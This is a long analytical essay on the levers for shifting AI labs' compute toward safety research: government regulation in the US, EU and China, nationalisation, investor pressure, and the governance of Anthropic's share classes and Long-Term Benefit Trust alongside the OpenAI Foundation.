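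The Act limits such a fine to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about $138 million, roughly the cost of a little over two days of its compute. The limit will rise quickly, but because it is based on the previous year's turnover, it will always lag behind the current revenue of a company growing this fast. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European lab that refused a military contract would have to rely on the contract's terms, as Constantin points out.

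California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law regulates how a lab divides its capacity. A company can comply with both while putting almost all its research compute into capabilities, provided it manages the risks of what it builds.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to a critical article in Reason, the list of traits would make some existing systems illegal. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders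 again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech.

A ban on further capability research would free a lot of capacity, but it would not determine how labs used it. They might move their chips to safety research, or simply serve more customers with their existing models. When the US government banned civilian car production in 1942, it was also ready to buy weapons from the carmakers. Without a similar buyer for safety research, labs might use the freed capacity for commercial services such as translation.

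President Trump is unlikely to sign anything like it. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Earlier that month he said he did not mind guardrails if they left the United States well placed against China. In October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. His administration has been willing to intervene in particular cases, as it did with Anthropic in February and again in June, but it resists rules that would apply to every lab.

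### What China can require

China's government has more legal power over its labs. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard behind the assessment requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should decline to answer. A 2017 law also requires every organisation to assist the state's intelligence work.

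These rules have made Chinese labs put real effort into controlling what their models say. Some of that work overlaps with safety research, because both involve learning how to make a model refuse reliably. But the rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they do little to restrain capability research. Officials have also encouraged companies to use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, which serves self-reliance more than safety.

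The Chinese government could go much further if it chose. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, wiping out most of a huge private industry within months. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed about 60,000 people and then built a successful business selling farm produce through online video, but most of its teachers had to find other work. No Western government has forced such a fast change on a private industry in peacetime. Beijing could presumably do the same to its AI labs, but it has shown little wish to, since it treats AI as central to economic growth and national power.

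### Would ownership help?

A government that owned a lab could decide directly how to use its chips. No state has nationalised a frontier lab, although Chinese state funds have invested in companies such as Zhipu. A US president would almost certainly need Congress's approval to nationalise one. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Buying shares is easier, and in 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.

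Government ownership did not keep the nuclear weapons laboratories from going back to weapons work, which is a reason for caution about nationalising AI labs. A nationalised lab would be safe from commercial pressure, but it would probably answer to the same officials who objected to Anthropic's limits.

### Do governments want safer labs?

Only governments can bind every competitor at once, which is the main reason to rely on them. The car industry's conversion to war production in 1942 is good evidence of this, and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the US government could act on AI just as fast.

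But the people who hold such power have to want the change, and the Soviet government mostly wanted to keep its arms industry intact. American officials have so far used their strongest powers to get AI for the military with fewer limits, to keep certain models out of foreign hands, and to slow China down. They saw each use as serving the country's security, but none moved a lab's research towards safety.

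This could change if leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as they fear a rival getting it. The June suspensions show that an administration opposed to regulation will hold back a model it considers dangerous. But a government frightened of what its labs were building might take over the work and continue it in secret, as the United States did with nuclear weapons.

A willing government would also have influence over only the labs that are in its jurisdiction or depend on its chips and customers. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an international answer in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses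 of AI.

Disclosure and independent checks would help, because a government cannot enforce a division of compute without knowing how labs use theirs. But the compact is still a proposal, and neither the United States, which has the leading labs, nor China, which has their closest followers, appears to have endorsed it. Burnham has suggested that Britain should settle international principles before passing its own AI law.

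## Can investors and boards redirect a lab?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides how to use the company's resources. Shareholders who wanted a lab to do more safety research could therefore replace the board if they had enough votes, without a new law or an international compact. But at the leading labs, most shareholders don't have enough votes, because a few founders, a trust or a foundation control the choice of directors.

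### What an investor can do

Investors with voting shares elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers. They do not vote on budgets, so they cannot directly decide how a lab divides its compute. They can propose a resolution asking for a report or a new policy, but the company can usually ignore it even if it passes.

A large investor may also negotiate for a board seat. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that before the company listed, holders of its preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, who works for a venture capital firm.

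Investors have the most influence when a company needs new money. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with the sum to be halved if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. An investor could similarly require a lab to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research as a condition of funding, but none is known to have done so.

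Selling shares is a weaker form of pressure. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic's shares fell back close to their offer price of $83 on the second day of trading, but those trades were between investors and did not change what the company had raised. A lasting fall would mean that future share sales raised less money, and it would leave employees poorer. However, the shares would go to buyers who may care less about safety.

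Investors can also sue the directors, though the law gives them little to sue over if a lab neglects safety.

### Who chooses the directors?

| Lab | Who chooses the board | Position of outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three directors alone and a fourth with a board committee's consent. The founders control the election of the other three. | Cannot outvote the founders |
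| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director. | Cannot appoint anyone |
| Google DeepMind | It belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes. | Cannot outvote the two founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60 percent of the votes. | Cannot outvote Zuckerberg |

#### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has an unusually complicated share structure, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but generally no vote.

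A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Judging by Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for 5 percent of Anthropic, the seven together own about a tenth of it.

The founders' special share required existing investors to give up some of their power, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking them to approve it. They may not have minded much, because technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 have done better over their first three years than those with a single class, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

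A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust holds the single Class T share, which gives it power over directors but no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board.

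The qualification matters. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

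A disputed appointment can go to a vote of the employees, who hold Class E shares that carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If the employees sided with the trust, it would presumably get its fourth director.

In late October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Judging by the trustees' careers, that seems fair. One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, is a well-known alignment researcher, but he left the trust and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in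 September.

### Who would have to agree?

Suppose someone wanted Anthropic to move 20 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research.

Dario Amodei could probably order a large shift toward safety research himself, but he would want the board's support, which means four votes out of seven. He and his sister are both directors, so they would need two more. The directors the trust elects would be unlikely to object, and outside shareholders would have no vote on it.

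If Amodei opposed the shift, the trust could not order it, because the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust would have to elect directors willing to overrule Amodei, and the three it can elect on its own are one short of a majority. Those three directors would need the support of the seventh director or of someone the founders had elected.

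Leaving the seventh seat empty might favour the chief executive. In October, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, and the charter then let the chief executive break ties, according to loops. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei would decide when the board split three to three.

Even a board majority might not be able to redirect Anthropic. The directors might have to replace Amodei to do so, and many employees might leave with him. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats after most of the staff threatened to leave.

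Outside investors alone could not pass even an advisory resolution for the shift without some of the founders' votes. So the founders could redirect Anthropic almost alone, and hardly anyone could redirect it against their wishes. The employees come closest to being able to, since they might be able to settle a dispute over the seventh director and could refuse to work for a new chief executive.

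### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger legal powers than Anthropic's trust. It could replace the whole board with people who favoured safety research, without any investor's consent. These powers do not depend on the size of its stake. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company, whereas Microsoft held about 27 percent after the 2025 restructuring and cannot appoint any directors.

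But the foundation would mostly be supervising itself, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The foundation also gains when OpenAI's value rises. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) point out that the foundation's directors choose which causes it funds, so a decision that lowers OpenAI's profits also leaves them less to give away. Anthropic's trustees have no such interest in the company's profits. The foundation, which has more power to redirect its lab than the trustees do, therefore also has a stronger financial reason not to.

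### Shareholder proposals at the large technology companies

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders keep control through shares with ten votes each. Neither company is a public benefit corporation, so their directors have no legal duty to weigh a public purpose against profit.

Shareholders of these companies have still tried to influence their work on AI, as have shareholders of Microsoft and Amazon, which are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Four votes in 2024 show how much support they found:

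| Company | Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee to oversee AI | About 10% |
| Meta | May 2024 | A report on false information from generative AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | A report on false information from generative AI | About 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on how the company obtains data to train AI | About 36% |

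The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside investors. If Zuckerberg voted against the proposal, the 17 percent in favour at Meta came from the roughly 40 percent of votes he doesn't control, so more than two-fifths of the outside vote supported it. The same calculation for Alphabet gives more than a third.

The proposals also failed at Amazon and Microsoft, where nobody holds a majority of the votes, so founder control was not the only obstacle. Large investment funds cast many of the votes at such companies, and they often side with management.

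Little seems to have changed after the votes. Microsoft publishes an annual report on responsible AI, but it had already promised the White House such a report in 2023. Eight months after the Alphabet vote, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Shareholders may have had slightly more effect at Microsoft in 2025. That summer a group of them, concerned mainly about the company's work for the Israeli military, proposed a report on whether its checks stopped customers from using its technology to violate human rights. In September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. Employee protests and a newspaper investigation into the unit's surveillance of Palestinians were probably more important causes, and the proposal failed in December.

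Companies can also now keep such proposals off the ballot more easily. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding proposals for the coming season. No AI proposal at any of the four companies appears to have won a majority by late 2026.

None of these proposals asked a company to move compute or staff to safety research. A proposal that did might never reach a vote, because American rules let companies leave proposals about their ordinary business off the ballot, and a lab's use of its chips could easily count as ordinary business. A request to publish the share of compute that goes to safety would have a better chance. It would give outsiders the figure they need to check a lab's promises, though it would not redirect anything.

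### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. That purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

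The law does not say how much weight each deserves. Directors may approve a large shift to safety research that lowers profits if they are properly informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision a reasonable person could defend. They could also approve almost no safety research under the same conditions. Their firmest additional duty is to report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public purpose. OpenAI's directors have less discretion because the attorneys general made them put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security questions.

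Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example of what public benefit status can change. When Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, the price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account. The law might similarly protect Anthropic's directors if they refused to sell the company to someone who planned to close its safety teams.

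#### Who can sue?

Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests properly. As Fried and Reiter explain, Delaware law gives directors no duty to members of the public who would benefit from the company's purpose. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue over the injury, but could not ask a court to make the lab do more safety research.

Shareholders who sue an unlisted company must also together own at least 2 percent of its shares. At a listed company, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million worth was about 22,500 shares. Thousands of investors, including some employees, probably own that many.

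Few of them are likely to sue to reduce the company's profits, and those who did would probably lose, since courts rarely replace a board's business judgement with their own. In the best-known attempt to enforce a lab's mission in court, Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI as a charity, sued the company for abandoning its original purpose. A federal jury decided against him in May 2026. His claims did not depend on the law of public benefit corporations, so nobody has yet tested that law at a frontier lab.

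A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk's AI company, xAI, kept that status for only about a year, according to lecture slides by Gadinis (2026). Anthropic would find it harder to abandon its structure because several groups would have to agree.

### Money already committed

By the time Anthropic listed its shares, its managers had promised to spend far more than the company had. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke et al.) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In October, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably include different things, but either is enormous relative to Anthropic's revenue.

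According to Zinner, the listing and a simultaneous private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs. With the $131 billion Anthropic already had, that makes $248 billion, less than half of the lower estimate. The company will have to pay for the rest from future revenue, loans or further share sales.

These agreements let directors decide what the chips do, but limit how much revenue the board can afford to give up. If the board moved compute from paying customers to safety research, Anthropic might not be able to pay its suppliers. Moving it from capability research instead would not reduce revenue at first. But the company presumably expects better models to bring in much of the revenue that will pay for the later years of these contracts, so even this choice becomes harder to sustain as the commitments grow.

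#### Suppliers who own shares

Some of the companies that Anthropic has to pay have also invested in it. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment and has offered to lend it money to help pay the rent. On 20 November, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. It can now earn money from the equipment, any loan and a rise in the share price.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares, which gave Anthropic cash immediately. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could have asked Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions, but the purchase reduced that amount to $10 billion.

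These suppliers might not resist redirection. They earn the same rent from a chip whether Anthropic uses it to train a new model or to test an old one for deception. But they want Anthropic to keep ordering more chips, and it will probably order more if its models improve quickly. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might not mind if Anthropic slowed down.

A supplier that also lends to a lab would influence it through contracts rather than votes, since it can set conditions for a loan or decline to renew it. If Anthropic ever struggled to pay its bills, those conditions might matter more than anything the Class A shareholders could do.

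Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, arguing that the investors who supplied this capital are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. That seems too strong. Eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and its share price rose. But a delay of that length costs investors much less than a permanent reduction in capability research would, so their reaction does not show that they would accept such a reduction.

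### Advising and stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They think that labs currently build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can check the systems and warn of problems, and investors can price the risk but more often reward speed. By their definition, someone who can only recommend a stop does not have control.

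By this standard, Anthropic's trust mostly advises. Under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Fried and Reiter say the notice period for some major transactions was five days. That might give the trustees time to lobby or remove a director, but not to find a replacement and win a board vote.

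Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It is unclear whether they can stop anything. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

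OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt a release but has never publicly done so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call such a power "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. They want each lab to name the person who can stop a system, say when that authority took effect, and publish how many decisions people have challenged, changed or stopped. A lab could do this without slowing down or consulting its rivals, and its investors could reasonably ask for it.

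Even a real power to stop a lab would not be enough to redirect it, because the chief executive would still decide how to use its chips next. A safety committee could bargain, for example by refusing to approve a release until the lab had finished certain safety research. But only managers and the directors above them can assign a fixed share of compute to safety and keep it there.

### Does insulation protect the mission?

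Anthropic's leaders think the founders' control will protect the company's mission from investors. The argument has some merit. A chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss may hesitate to delay a profitable model, while Amodei can delay one knowing that the founders have most of the votes. Most investors bought their shares to make money, so giving them more power would probably not lead to more safety research.

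This argument has limits, because voting control lets founders put a mission ahead of profit but doesn't motivate them to do so. At Alphabet, Page and Brin had voting control when Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and they still had it when the company dropped the promise in 2025. Outside shareholders could not have forced them to keep the promise or to drop it.

Trusts and foundations are supposed to solve this problem by giving power to people with a duty to the mission. Critics often say they will do too little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the agreement behind the trust could easily leave it with no practical power, even if nobody intended that. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, warned that investors and employees paid in shares tend to pull a lab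 away from its mission, whatever its formal structure. The note took Sam Altman's return in 2023 as a sign that this might already have happened at OpenAI.

#### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter also worry about the opposite danger. They found only three companies in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors whose interests sharply conflicted with it. The three were OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

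When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. This harmed Unilever, as several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, which the board had tried to prevent.

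Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where all but one of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats and several safety researchers later left. They conclude that guardians can be worse than useless.

Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and Unilever's troubles had other causes, including a failed bid for a large healthcare business. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. More importantly, both boards failed after a sudden confrontation. A board that raised safety research's share of compute by a few points each year would give investors and staff much less reason to revolt.

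Before Anthropic listed its shares, it had a partial remedy that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. A large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the company did not disclose how large. Fried told Gioino that this would make the trustees back off if investors strongly disliked their plans. The kill switch therefore made the trustees less likely to act recklessly, but also less likely to insist on an expensive shift to safety research.

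The founders now have most of this restraining power, and they have said more about the dangers of AI than most investors have, so insulation is probably good for safety at Anthropic for now. But if the founders changed their minds, the trust would need one more uncontested board seat to overrule them. A trust that could fill its fourth seat without the founders' consent would be a stronger safeguard, because the trustees have no money at stake, but it would also bring back some of the risk that Fried and Reiter describe.

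When the founders' share eventually disappears, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Only about a third of the board will be up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By that time, the trustees may all be people who never knew the founders, and the compute contracts signed in 2026 may still have years to run.
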